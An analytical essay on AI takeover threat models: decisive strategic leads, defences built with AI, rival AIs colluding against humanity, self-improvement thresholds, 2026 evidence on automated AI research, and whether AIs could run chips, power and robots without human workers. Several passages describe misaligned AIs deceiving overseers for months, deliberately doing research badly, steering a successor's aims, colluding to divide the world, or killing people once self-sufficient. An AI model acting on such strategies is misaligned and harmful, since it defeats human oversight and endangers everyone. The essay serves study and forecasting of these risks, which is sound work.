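Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that gradual progress would give people warnings and better tools. He bases his claim about warnings on the history of engineering, in which low-power nuclear chain reactions came before nuclear explosions and small aircraft crashed before large ones. He expects the developers of an advanced AI to have years of experience with similar but simpler systems, and to have been surprised by them.

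He expected people to have these tools because he thought superhuman ability would first appear as "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a limited job, such as translating a text or designing an aircraft. Someone could eventually use these services to build a superintelligent agent with aims of its own, but by then people would have superhuman advice and security. Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff* quotes him as finding it "extremely implausible" that humanity would face high-level AI before some group of capable, well-funded people had AI that could be strategically decisive in their hands.

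He therefore distinguishes "supercapabilities" from Bostrom's "superpowers". A supercapability is an ability enormous by present standards. A superpower must also far exceed everyone else's combined ability. An AI that could break into any computer of 2019 would have a superpower in 2019, but perhaps not in a world where AIs of similar skill had spent years repairing the software.

Drexler also describes how people might prepare. Some AIs would invent attacks while others designed defences, in simulations that favoured the attackers. Governments would then build the defences that won, with plenty of resources to spare, and watch for anyone assembling dangerous equipment. He thinks people prepared this way could live alongside superintelligent agents that didn't share their values. However, he is describing a possible world, and he admits that he leaves open how mutually suspicious governments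 would get there.

Part of his forecast has already failed. Leading companies train a few general-purpose models and run them as agents, so the systems people would use for defence are often the ones they might need to defend against. His claim about timing has held up better, since AI is finding thousands of software flaws for defenders to fix before anyone has had to fight a superintelligence. But people with a tool that is "decisive in human hands" might use it against everyone else.

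OpenAI's breakout was a small failure of the kind Drexler expected, and people could recover from it. But it casts doubt on Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 claim that controlling AI without first aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

Small AI failures help people prevent a large one only if the failures are similar. Issawiki describes a path in which AI progresses gradually up to some threshold and then suddenly pulls ahead. People would have plenty of time to experiment with narrow systems, but safety methods that worked on those might not work on a very different general AI. This objection is weaker if progress stays gradual, because each generation of AI is then fairly similar to the last. Even then, Christiano worries that AIs may learn to avoid only the offences that people can catch.

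### Defenders with AI of their own

Lee argues that if everyone has a superhuman assistant, they can ask it how to stop an AI that is trying to take over. Lee compares this to chess, where a person will lose to the best software but has a much fairer fight with good software of their own. According to Koçak and colleagues, LeCun similarly argues that a personal assistant would block an AI's attempts at persuasion as a spam filter blocks junk mail, and that new threats have always led to new countermeasures. Yampolskiy answers that people can recover from a successful cyberattack but not from extinction.

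Buterin worked out this defence in more detail in his reply to *AI 2027*. He expects software to become very secure eventually, because developers could use the same bug-finding AIs as attackers and remove serious flaws before releasing a program. He concedes that an AI available only to attackers would find many flaws in the short run. The backlog of unrepaired flaws in 2026 suggests that this period isn't over. To counter manipulation, he wants people to have AIs that are loyal to them and run on their own devices. The Taiwanese app Message Checker already does a simple version of this by checking messages for rumours and suspicious links.

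He uses disease to illustrate how several modest measures can combine to have a large effect. Cleaner indoor air might reduce the spread of an airborne infection fourfold. Quick tests that lead infected people to isolate might reduce it threefold, and a general boost to the immune system might reduce it by another factor of 1.5. Together, these measures would reduce it eighteenfold (4 × 3 × 1.5), which he thinks would stop even measles from spreading. Multiplying the factors is valid only if each measure works as well alongside the others as it would alone.

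Buterin acknowledges that these defences work only if no single AI controls the police and security systems of every place, can disable them all at once by hacking, or controls what people read so completely that nobody prepares. A society that had already let one company's AI run its infrastructure would fail the first condition, however many sensors and filters it owned.

Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own version of *AI 2027*, and predicted that Buterin would struggle to decide who built the protective tools. In the original scenario, nobody can build an AI that resists superhuman persuasion until 2028, and by then a misaligned AI may already be undermining the people who try. Kokotajlo also questioned Buterin's preference for making potential victims harder to hurt over hunting down attackers. Societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, because giving everyone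 body armour isn't practical.

It can also be hard to recognise that an AI is holding something back. Kokotajlo compared a company's employees with today's public, which cannot easily tell whether OpenAI is behaving reasonably or dangerously when it doesn't adopt the reforms that outside experts would choose. He argued that some employees would become suspicious of their AI, but not enough of them to act. Lukas Finnveden, another AI researcher, thought that a company whose whole staff wanted better defences would have far more influence over its AI than a few critics have over OpenAI.

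Most of these replies are weaker if progress is gradual. Kokotajlo agreed that a longer timeline leaves more room to build defences. Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's co-author on *AI 2027*, pointed out that misaligned AIs would have to keep people from learning how to test whether an AI is aligned, possibly for a long time. He thought a superintelligence could probably manage this, but that the need to do so might significantly constrain AIs that were only somewhat superhuman.

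### How long a lead would have to be

If AI progresses gradually in many places, a project that gets ahead will still have competitors close behind. Koçak and colleagues found that LeCun also makes this argument. Breakthroughs spread quickly through the technology industry, so nobody keeps a decisive advantage for long.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a fairly short lead might be enough. He accepted, for the sake of argument, Christiano's description of the future as the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, then looked at the military advantage that technological leads had given in the past. By 1860, one iron-hulled steamship could defeat a whole fleet of the best warships of 1850. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 could have beaten the whole world of 1910. He claimed that on several occasions in the last 300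 years, the strongest state could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years before. No state conquered the world in practice, because its rivals were never that far behind.

Thirty years of progress would take 3 years at 10 times the speed and less than four months at 100 times the speed. A lead of that length might therefore be decisive.

The historical claim is plausible for battles but less so for lasting control. The United States was far more than 30 years ahead of the Taliban in military technology, and it still left Afghanistan after two decades. But an AI that didn't need people would not have to govern them.

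Critics objected that one project could get so far ahead only by innovating faster than the rest of the world put together. Kokotajlo answered with a simple model in which every project can use all public discoveries as well as its own secret ones. Suppose there are five projects. The leader makes 12 discoveries a year and keeps them all secret, while the other four make 10 each and publish everything. After a year the leader can use 52 discoveries and each of the others only 40, although the leader made less than a quarter of the total. If the others also kept their discoveries secret, the leader would have 12 and they would have 10 each, so most of the lead in this example comes from the other projects publishing their work.

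He thought a project could keep its secrets for long enough because research would speed up but spying would not. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still didn't have a bomb until four years after the United States. Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but secrets are harder to keep across a whole economy than in one laboratory. Funding was no obstacle either, since investors and parent companies were already willing to cover an AI company's losses for years. He thought there was at least a 30 percent chance that some project would be able to take over the world if it chose to.

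### The flaw in the argument

Kokotajlo later concluded that a central part of this argument was wrong. The argument treats the lead as a fixed amount of calendar time, but faster progress also lets the followers catch up faster. Suppose the second-best project is a year behind and research everywhere becomes ten times faster. The second project can then do a year's worth of the old research in about five weeks, so the leader's lead shrinks from a year to about five weeks, even though it is still ahead by the same amount of technology.

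The original argument works if each project speeds up only when it reaches a certain level itself, for example because it uses its own secret AI for research. The leader then has a year of fast progress before its rival speeds up.

| Who becomes ten times faster | Lead in calendar time | Lead in years of progress at the old speed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 year | 1 year |
| Everyone at once | 0.1 years | 1 year |
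| Each project on reaching the leader's level | 1 year | 10 years |

Kokotajlo now thought that a decisive advantage became less likely the more widely the speed-up was shared, and sharing is a large part of what people mean by a soft takeoff. He still believed that a soft takeoff could lead to a decisive advantage, most likely if the leading project gained much more from its own AI than everyone else did. That is harder to achieve without recursive self-improvement, so his correction supports the sceptics most strongly in the case considered here.

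Buterin also pointed out in an interview with 80,000 Hours that if every AI grows exponentially at the same rate, one that starts 10 percent ahead stays 10 percent ahead. If growth is faster than exponential, its percentage lead increases. For example, suppose two AIs start with abilities of 1 and 1.1, and each grows at a rate proportional to its ability, with the weaker one starting at 100 percent a year. After 0.8 years, the weaker AI will be at 5 and the stronger one at about 9.2. After 0.9 years, they will be at 10 and 110. Buterin's worst case is a single sudden discovery that lets whoever makes it find all the later ones first.

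A small lead could still matter if making AI safe takes extra time. Kokotajlo said in 2025 that he would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of one another, even during an intelligence explosion. But at least one of them would need an aligned AI, and he expected the extra work of aligning it to delay a company by more than three months. The most careful company would then no longer be one of the leaders. With slower progress, a three-month delay would matter much less.

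### Whether rival AIs would protect people

Even if no AI is far ahead of the others, rival AIs protect humanity only if some of them side with humans. Lee argues that a company will run many separate copies of its best model, because one copy can't use all the available computing power efficiently, and that this limits how much power any one copy can gain. This is a reasonable reply to Bostrom's scenario of a single all-powerful AI, but a poor one to Karnofsky's, because the copies in his scenario all have the same goal.

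Drexler thinks people can set AIs against each other, by giving them competing tasks or having one check another's work, and that collusion between them would be fragile. Abram Demski, commenting on Kokotajlo's post, was less confident. He wrote that even hundreds of leading companies would all train their AIs with similar methods on similar data, so the AIs might turn out much alike. Vaid's experiments give Drexler some support, because models from different developers reacted differently to the same chance to cheat, though this was a small temptation compared with a share of the world.

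Finnveden thought that if several superintelligences existed and all of them were misaligned, they would probably be willing and able to overthrow humanity together and divide the gains. Another reader suggested that one of them might do better by siding with humans against the others in return for, say, 80 percent of all future resources. Thane Ruthenis replied that humans couldn't enforce such a deal, and that the AI would betray them once they were no longer useful. Finnveden wasn't certain of his prediction, but he doubted that humanity would make a believable offer on that scale.

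In his argument about leads, Kokotajlo noted that by 1910 any of the great powers could have taken over Africa, Asia and South America if the others had not stood in its way. They did check one another, and no single empire ruled the world, but a handful of advanced countries still divided most of it among themselves. At the Berlin Conference of 1884 and 1885, European governments agreed on rules for claiming African territory without inviting any African rulers. The balance of power had prevented a war between the rivals but had not protected anyone else. However, people still own the data centres that every rival AI would need, whereas African rulers never owned the ships and factories that European armies relied on.

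## Would self-improvement come first anyway?

A common objection to this scenario is that an AI clever enough to defeat humanity would also be clever enough to build a better AI, and would do that first. If so, takeover without self-improvement would be possible in principle but would rarely happen, because an intelligence explosion would nearly always come first.

### Two thresholds

According to Mennen, whether an intelligence explosion comes before a possible takeover depends on which of two skills an AI develops far enough first. An intelligence explosion starts when an AI is sufficiently better than human researchers at creating AIs and is motivated to create them. A takeover becomes possible when an AI is sufficiently better than humanity at getting what it wants from the world.

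For illustration, suppose that, with humans directing the research, AI would cross the research threshold in month 30 and the takeover threshold in month 36. If the self-improvement loop takes two months, the explosion is over by month 32, and any AI that attempts a takeover is vastly superhuman. If the loop takes two years, the explosion ends in month 54, and an AI could attempt a takeover in month 36 while only modestly superhuman. With these dates, a takeover can come before the end of the explosion whenever the loop takes longer than six months.

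Even a slow self-improvement loop would speed up research a little, though, and make takeover possible sooner. If progress doubled in speed from month 30, the remaining six months of work would take three, and takeover would become possible in month 33. Part of that AI's capability would then come from self-improvement, even though no intelligence explosion had occurred.

In 2017 there was some reason to expect AI to cross the takeover threshold first. Mennen observed that AIs weren't yet good at programming other AIs, so it wouldn't be very surprising if they found this extremely hard. He saw no strong reason to think that taking over the world would be harder. Turchin added in the comments that AIs already beat people at warlike games such as chess and Go, but had no similar success in self-improvement. Other readers replied that a real conflict has no fixed set of moves, and that AI was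 bad at dealing with real-world constraints.

Since then, AI research has become one of the things AIs do best, partly because of how developers train them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. A program passes or fails its tests within seconds, but an AI can't practise winning over a country's generals a million times, because each attempt might take years to succeed or fail.

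Hacking is easier to practise than most other skills a takeover needs, so it may develop alongside programming. The others will probably take longer. AI companies are also trying hard to automate their own research, while none of them is trying to build an AI that can overthrow humanity.

### Why an AI might not build a successor

An AI that could build a better one might still choose not to if it couldn't give its successor its own aims. Mennen thought an AI with an explicit description of its preferences would be unlikely to have this problem, because it could pass the description on. But humans have no such description, and neither do most present AIs. Whatever aims a language model has are spread over billions of parameters set by training, and neither the developer nor the model can read them off. A model that trained a new network from scratch could choose the data and the scoring,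 but it couldn't be sure what aims the new network would have.

Some kinds of improvement avoid this problem. An AI can run more copies of itself, or give them better tools and notes, without changing its parameters. It can also write software that runs the same model faster. It could train a successor to imitate its answers, which would probably pass on much of its behaviour, though perhaps not the aims behind it. The problem is worst when the successor has a new design and learns from new tasks, but these changes often bring large gains. Turchin expected a cautious AI to improve more slowly and gradually.

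A bigger weakness in the argument is that companies, not AIs, currently decide when to build a new model. If an AI refuses to help, its developer can use another AI or human staff, and the successor will still be built, with aims the AI had no part in choosing. Refusing protects the AI's aims only if it can stop the whole project. An AI that understood this might do better to help and try to influence the result, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*. It might also deliberately do the research badly, which would slow the self-improvement loop.

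Current AI systems don't seem reluctant to train new models. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) describes asking an AI, as an ordinary user, to train the largest language model it could from scratch. It did so after a single prompt, and when he asked for a better model, it tried and evaluated many kinds of improvements. But the new model was far weaker than the AI that built it, so this doesn't show how an AI would treat a successor that might replace it.

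An AI might also build a successor with different aims because it didn't notice the difference or didn't care. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* warns that the rare misalignment in current models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood. In that case, the successor problem would make an intelligence explosion more dangerous without making it less likely.

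Mennen noted that humans might prefer an AI that is wary of starting an intelligence explosion. An AI without an explicit description of its preferences is more likely to be wary, but it is probably also harder to align with human values.

### What the 2026 evidence measures

The best-known measure of progress is METR's "time horizon", the time a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

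The trend in time horizons is more certain than their length in hours. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. This changed the estimated doubling time by less than 10 percent, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. An estimated horizon of 27 hours could therefore be as short as 12 hours or as long as 62.

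These are mostly software tasks with checkable answers, and METR found that models did much worse on tasks that call for judgement. When it had models design new tests of AI ability, its staff considered none of the tests useful, Newsroom America reported. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

AI companies' measurements of their own research also show less impressive results than benchmarks suggest. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but only 25 percent of complex coding tasks in inference, the work of running finished models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that, at an 80 percent success rate, benchmark trends imply a horizon 33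 times the one OpenAI measured internally and 41 times the one Google measured. Benchmark tasks usually come with clear instructions, unlike much real research.

Anthropic has published the most detail about code. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic also reported that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a securities filing that October, the company put Claude's share for September above 90 percent and the code per engineer at over 45 times the 2024 level. These figures measure the quantity of code, and Anthropic wrote that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the productivity gain.

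In March, 130 of Anthropic's research staff gave a more direct estimate, and their median answer was that the newest model let them produce about four times as much. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. In May, METR (2026) criticised the sample size and framing of an Anthropic survey on model use, and said the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk.

Other tests are closer to actual research. Anthropic measures how much each new model can speed up the code that trains a small AI. The average speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In another experiment, AI agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results, while two human researchers closed 23 percent in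 about a week. But people chose the problem and the scoring, and the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

Anthropic also tested models' judgement, using 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. An AI judge, given the outcome of each session, rated the best model's next step better than the human's 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent for a model five months older. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20 percent of the time.

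Anthropic also estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. This figure measures who directs the work and relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the research by mid-2027 and could do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining work is no harder to automate than the work Claude already leads.

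### Faster research and a loop that feeds itself

None of these figures measures how much faster AI is improving. METR investigated that at Anthropic over eleven weeks, using internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main estimate, that Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate on a combined index of benchmarks (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

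METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If so, AI help alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. But outsiders can check little of this because, according to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

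A speed-up of 1.7 times is large, but it isn't an explosion, which requires each improvement to make the next one arrive sooner. AI could make research 1.7 times faster for decades without that speed-up growing.

Whether it does depends on how much each new generation of AI speeds up research and how much more work the next one takes to build. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one generation takes 12 months to build and that each generation doubles the speed of research.

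| Work needed for each generation, compared with the last | Months to build each of four generations |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1 |
| Twice as much | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| Three times as much | 12, 18, 27, 40.5 |

If the work grows by half each time, the intervals shrink so quickly that any number of generations would fit into four years, until progress hit some limit. If the work triples each time, progress slows, even though AIs do more and more of the work. AI makes research faster in all three cases, so we cannot tell which case we are in just by observing that it does.

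Conitzer found that even specialists mean different things by self-improvement. In October 2026, at an event run by the safety organisation FAR.AI, he joined a working group that tried to list conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with it. The members first had to settle whether the term covers cases where people are still needed for some steps, as they already are in AI research today. They also considered an AI that does everything except obtain hardware and approve its own proposals. Conitzer doubts that human approval would mean much by then, since people might no longer understand the work and might accept the AI's assurance that it was safe.

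He also describes three levels the outcome could reach if the process took off. At the lowest, AI is a much stronger version of today's. It hacks systems and proves theorems with ease but affects the physical world only through existing connections. At the next, it runs robot factories and builds new ones, but people can still understand its reasoning. At the highest, it thinks in concepts people can't grasp, and asking for our opinion would be as pointless as asking a dog whether to move to Japan or Turkey.

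This matters for the order of events because Mennen assumed that an explosion would soon bring a decisive advantage. It probably would at Conitzer's higher two levels. At the lowest, an AI could emerge brilliant at mathematics and hacking but still dependent on machines that people own and run. It would still have to acquire factories and power stations, much like an AI that had never improved itself. Anthropic expects something fairly modest, writing that recursive improvement alone does not suggest an immediate change in industry, society or markets.

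### The case against an explosion

Machine-learning researchers were divided about an intelligence explosion before most of this evidence existed. In a 2023 survey described by the Future of Life Institute, 53 percent thought there was at least a 50 percent chance that automated research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years.

The main philosophical objection is that an intelligence explosion needs growth to keep accelerating through many rounds, and defenders of the idea have given little reason to expect that. Good ideas tend to become harder to find. Keeping up the doubling of transistors on a chip took about eighteen times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. But the doubling continued because companies hired more people. AIs could add to the research workforce much faster than universities can, so the history of chips doesn't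 show which row of the table applies to AI.

Another objection is that some parts of research can't go much faster. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the overall speed-up as

1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*),

where *p* is the share of the work that AI speeds up and *s* is how many times faster that part goes. Suppose coding was once 42 percent of the work of AI research, and AI now does it 45 times faster but helps with nothing else. Research as a whole would then go only about 1.7 times as fast. That happens to match METR's estimate, although more lines of code are not the same as faster coding. On these assumptions even instant coding would barely help further, and any larger gain would have to come from the other 58 percent.

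Human review became a bottleneck at Anthropic once Claude was writing so much of the code. Experiments also need computing power, and faster thinking does not produce more chips. When Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out what the eightfold rise in code implied for research, one reader replied that his team could now test more product ideas but found good ones about as often as before.

The remaining objection is that AI may lack the judgement to direct research. METR failed to get useful test designs from AI, and Claude did poorly when compared with researchers' good decisions. Anthropic replies that breakthroughs are rare and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If people did only the small part of the work that sets direction, each of them could steer far more of it than before. That is a good argument that progress will keep accelerating,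 but it doesn't show that each speedup would cause the next.

Some older sceptical arguments are out of date. AIs can now do real research, and Conitzer writes that AI researchers now struggle to name a concrete task that AI surely won't manage soon. Forecasts of only slight acceleration have also proved too low. According to Mowshowitz, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's team had also expected little acceleration.

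The acceleration could still have one-time causes. Epoch AI found that several measures of AI ability began rising faster around the release of reasoning models in 2024. These models work through a problem at length before answering, a technique that humans developed. METR likewise thought that causes other than AI had probably mattered more in late 2025.

Many people close to AI research expect much more of it to be automated soon. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI fully training its successor by the end of 2028 above 60 percent. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher. After METR's findings, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, moved their forecast of a "superhuman AI researcher" to 2027, assuming nobody deliberately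 slows down. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AIs.

AI will therefore probably cross Mennen's research threshold before it could take over the world. If the self-improvement loop then takes only a few months, takeover without an intelligence explosion becomes unlikely unless people stop the loop. If the loop takes years or stalls, AIs would for a long time be better than people at research, and perhaps at much else, without being vastly superhuman.

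### Signs of which is coming first

The clearest sign of a coming intelligence explosion would be AI speeding up research by a larger factor with each generation of models, without a matching rise in computing power. If that factor went from 1.7 to 3 and then to 6, the acceleration would be compounding. If it stayed near 2 while AIs wrote ever more code, some other part of the work would be limiting the speed of research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, so the next few assessments of the speedup should be informative.

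Better research judgement in AIs would also suggest that self-improvement will come first, for instance if METR's staff began to find AI-designed tests useful. The opposite order would seem more likely if AIs learned to run large organisations, manage physical production and keep up a deception for months while still poor at choosing research directions.

Outsiders may see these signs late. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who pointed out that the acceleration shows up only when one counts unreleased models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, judged it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

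## Could AIs do without human workers?

Even a superintelligent AI would run on electricity that people generate and chips that people make. If it killed those people before it could replace them, its computers would fail soon afterwards. This is why Sotala required his AI to be able to rebuild whatever its attack destroyed. An AI might rule the world while humans kept the power stations running, but to kill everyone and survive, it would need machines that could do all the work it depends on.

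An AI that did not care about surviving would be free of this limit, though survival would be an instrumental goal for most AIs.

### What a self-sufficient population must do

In *Self-sufficient AI*, a January 2026 essay in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra defines "self-sufficient AI" as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power plants and robots that support them, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

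Without human workers, the AIs' most urgent job would be using robots to maintain the power lines and the buildings that house their chips, and to replace whatever wore out. The AI population would also have to grow. At first, more efficient software might let the AIs run more copies on the same hardware, but those savings would run out. They would then have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build more data centres and power stations. Over longer periods they would need substitutes for scarce materials, ways to cope with the heat and pollution from their own industry, and protection against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra thinks all this would require new science.

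Ability alone does not satisfy Cotra's definition. Suppose AIs could build power stations with robots, but human workers still built them. If everyone then died, the AIs might not be able to make enough robots before the grid failed. Cotra doubts that such a gap between what AIs can do and what they are used for would last long. She expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their work as soon as they can, and she is sceptical that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years.

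She thought such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten. By her estimate, if a plague killed every human in early 2036, the AIs could probably keep operating for centuries.

This forecast relies on self-improvement more than the definition does. Cotra leaves an intelligence explosion out of the definition to keep the threshold low, but in a later post in Planned Obsolescence, she expects AIs to take over AI research first. The resulting AIs would learn mining, electrical engineering and chipmaking from far less data than present systems need. Without an intelligence explosion, AIs would have to learn those skills at the pace of ordinary engineering, and ten years would probably be too short.

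The later post also describes three stages in the automation of an industry. Machines reach "adequacy" when they can just barely keep production going without people. They reach "parity" when losing the machines would slow the industry more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when people only get in the way, as they now do in chess. Even adequacy is hard to reach. Cotra guesses that farm yields would fall by well over 90 percent without machines, but by 100 percent without people. If an AI killed everyone after barely reaching adequacy in chips and power, its production would collapse, but it could survive.

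### The debate between Cotra and Lee

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Timothy B. Lee debated Cotra's forecast with her and put the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10 percent. His median estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10 or 20 percent chance that it would never happen.

His pessimism comes from reporting on robots. Six years earlier he had visited a university where small wheeled robots were delivering lunches. They seemed to work well, and he wrote that they might soon be everywhere. The company has since grown a lot, but its robots are still not everywhere. He was not sure exactly why, but suspected a mixture of repairs, the human labour needed to look after the robots, and low profits. Similarly, Waymo's cars handled 99 percent of situations about ten years ago, but nobody could predict how long the remaining errors would take to fix.

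Cotra replied that factories already make thousands of humanoid robots. She suspects that poor "brains" are the main reason these robots aren't very useful, as was the case with self-driving cars. If she is right, better AI could make existing robots useful almost at once. Lee thinks their bodies are inadequate too. Dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking something up without crushing it requires exactly the right force, and human hands have an enormous number of touch sensors. He adds that a prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. He expects that once someone builds a robot with all the abilities of a person, producing 100 million or a billion cheap, reliable ones will take another 10 to 20 years.

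Some historical evidence supports Cotra's point about hands. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, points out that operators have used remote-controlled manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, adds that amputees have farmed and welded with prostheses that have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. So an intelligent operator can do a lot with clumsy hands. These examples don't answer Lee's point about durability, because people were always available to repair the equipment.

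Lee also expects companies to leave the last few tasks to people. A robot bolted to a factory floor can do 95 to 99 percent of a job, and it is cheaper to hire someone to bring it boxes of parts than to give it legs. People also have to climb telephone poles, crawl under buildings to connect cables, and do odd jobs at a particular mine in Chile. Because this work is scattered around the world, he thinks AIs would need far more than a few thousand people, perhaps tens of millions. Cotra guesses that AIs would need tens of millions today, but thinks a few thousand might eventually be enough, alongside millions of robots. The difference matters because an AI could find a few thousand people by threatening them or recruiting volunteers.

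Lee and Cotra also disagreed about tacit knowledge, the know-how that workers have but nobody has written down. Lee imagined every employee of the semiconductor industry disappearing while the machines and textbooks remained. He thought it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart production, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings keep a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra replied that companies will train AIs to do these jobs because automating them is profitable, and that more capable AIs will be able to learn by reading, experimenting and making mistakes. Her second argument is weaker after a catastrophe, when the AIs would have to learn before their existing chips and power stations failed.

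Lee and Cotra disagreed about whether automation would be profitable. Lee doubted that a chip factory without workers would run dramatically faster than one with them. Cotra replied that the main gain would come from building more factories, since AI companies were already straining the capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes their chips. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable, but suspected that the obstacle to building them was a lack of Taiwanese engineers' expertise. If so, companies have a strong motive to automate the work that is hardest to teach.

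Collier then asked about the thousands of other products that a chip factory depends on, where there is less incentive to train an AI for each job. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do this work, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing around the same time. Her forecast therefore depends on general-purpose robots, because if engineers only got better at building specialised ones, people would still do many of the jobs Lee listed.

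### What would change their minds

Both said they would watch progress in humanoid robots. Cotra would look for steadily improving hands, rising production, and robots that cope better when their surroundings change. She would also like someone to map the whole industry behind AI, record which jobs people still do, and track how many people it needs. If robotics stagnated over the next two or three years, she would expect the robot route to take longer.

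Lee cares especially about cost and ease of repair. He said a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even if they were not amazing, would be a sign that he was wrong. If robotics advanced quickly but companies made few humanoids, he would conclude that people were still essential.

The number of humanoid robots made each year has risen rapidly. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 in 2025. *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (Counterpoint Research, 2026) counts more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026. By the end of September, the total for the year was above 38,000, according to *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (Eastmoney, 2026). The head of a Chinese industry body gave a higher count, saying that China shipped more than 40,000 in the first half (廖, 2026, *China's humanoid robot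 shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*). That is so far above Counterpoint's count for the same period that the two probably don't cover the same kinds of machine.

The work these robots do is less impressive. IDC (2026), a market research firm, found that more than 85 percent of the humanoids deployed in 2025 were for performances, education, data collection and guided tours. Counterpoint's figures for early 2026 show more industrial use, with 13 percent of shipments going to manufacturing and 5 percent to warehouses and logistics, together only about 4,000 robots. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* reports a very different estimate by the research firm SAG, which put industrial and commercial uses at more than 70 percent. The estimates may differ partly because "commercial" could include robots that greet customers in shops.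 Eastmoney reports that robots serving the public in parks, shops and similar places accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter.

By Lee's test, the production figures support Cotra's view. They don't settle the question of repair, since a shipment count would include a robot that broke down after a week. The robots' skills also aren't close to what a mine or a chip factory would need. Binder reports that present systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, and Counterpoint describes groups of humanoids working on production lines for electronics and car parts, which are fairly orderly places with people nearby.

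### From power stations to mines

The industries in an AI economy would depend on one another in a loop. A power station needs new transformers from time to time. The transformers contain copper, which comes from mines that use trucks and pumps. Machine tools cut the parts for those trucks and pumps, chips control the machine tools, and the factory that makes the chips needs a power station. If one part of the loop failed and nobody could repair it, the rest would eventually stop.

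In *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, Binder studies how fast such a loop could grow if AIs and robots did all the work. He measures how long each industry's equipment takes to produce enough to replace itself and everything it uses up. An economy can't keep reproducing itself faster than its slowest essential industry, and he finds that with current technology this is energy. He expects electricity generation to take about four years to double, and another two to double again.

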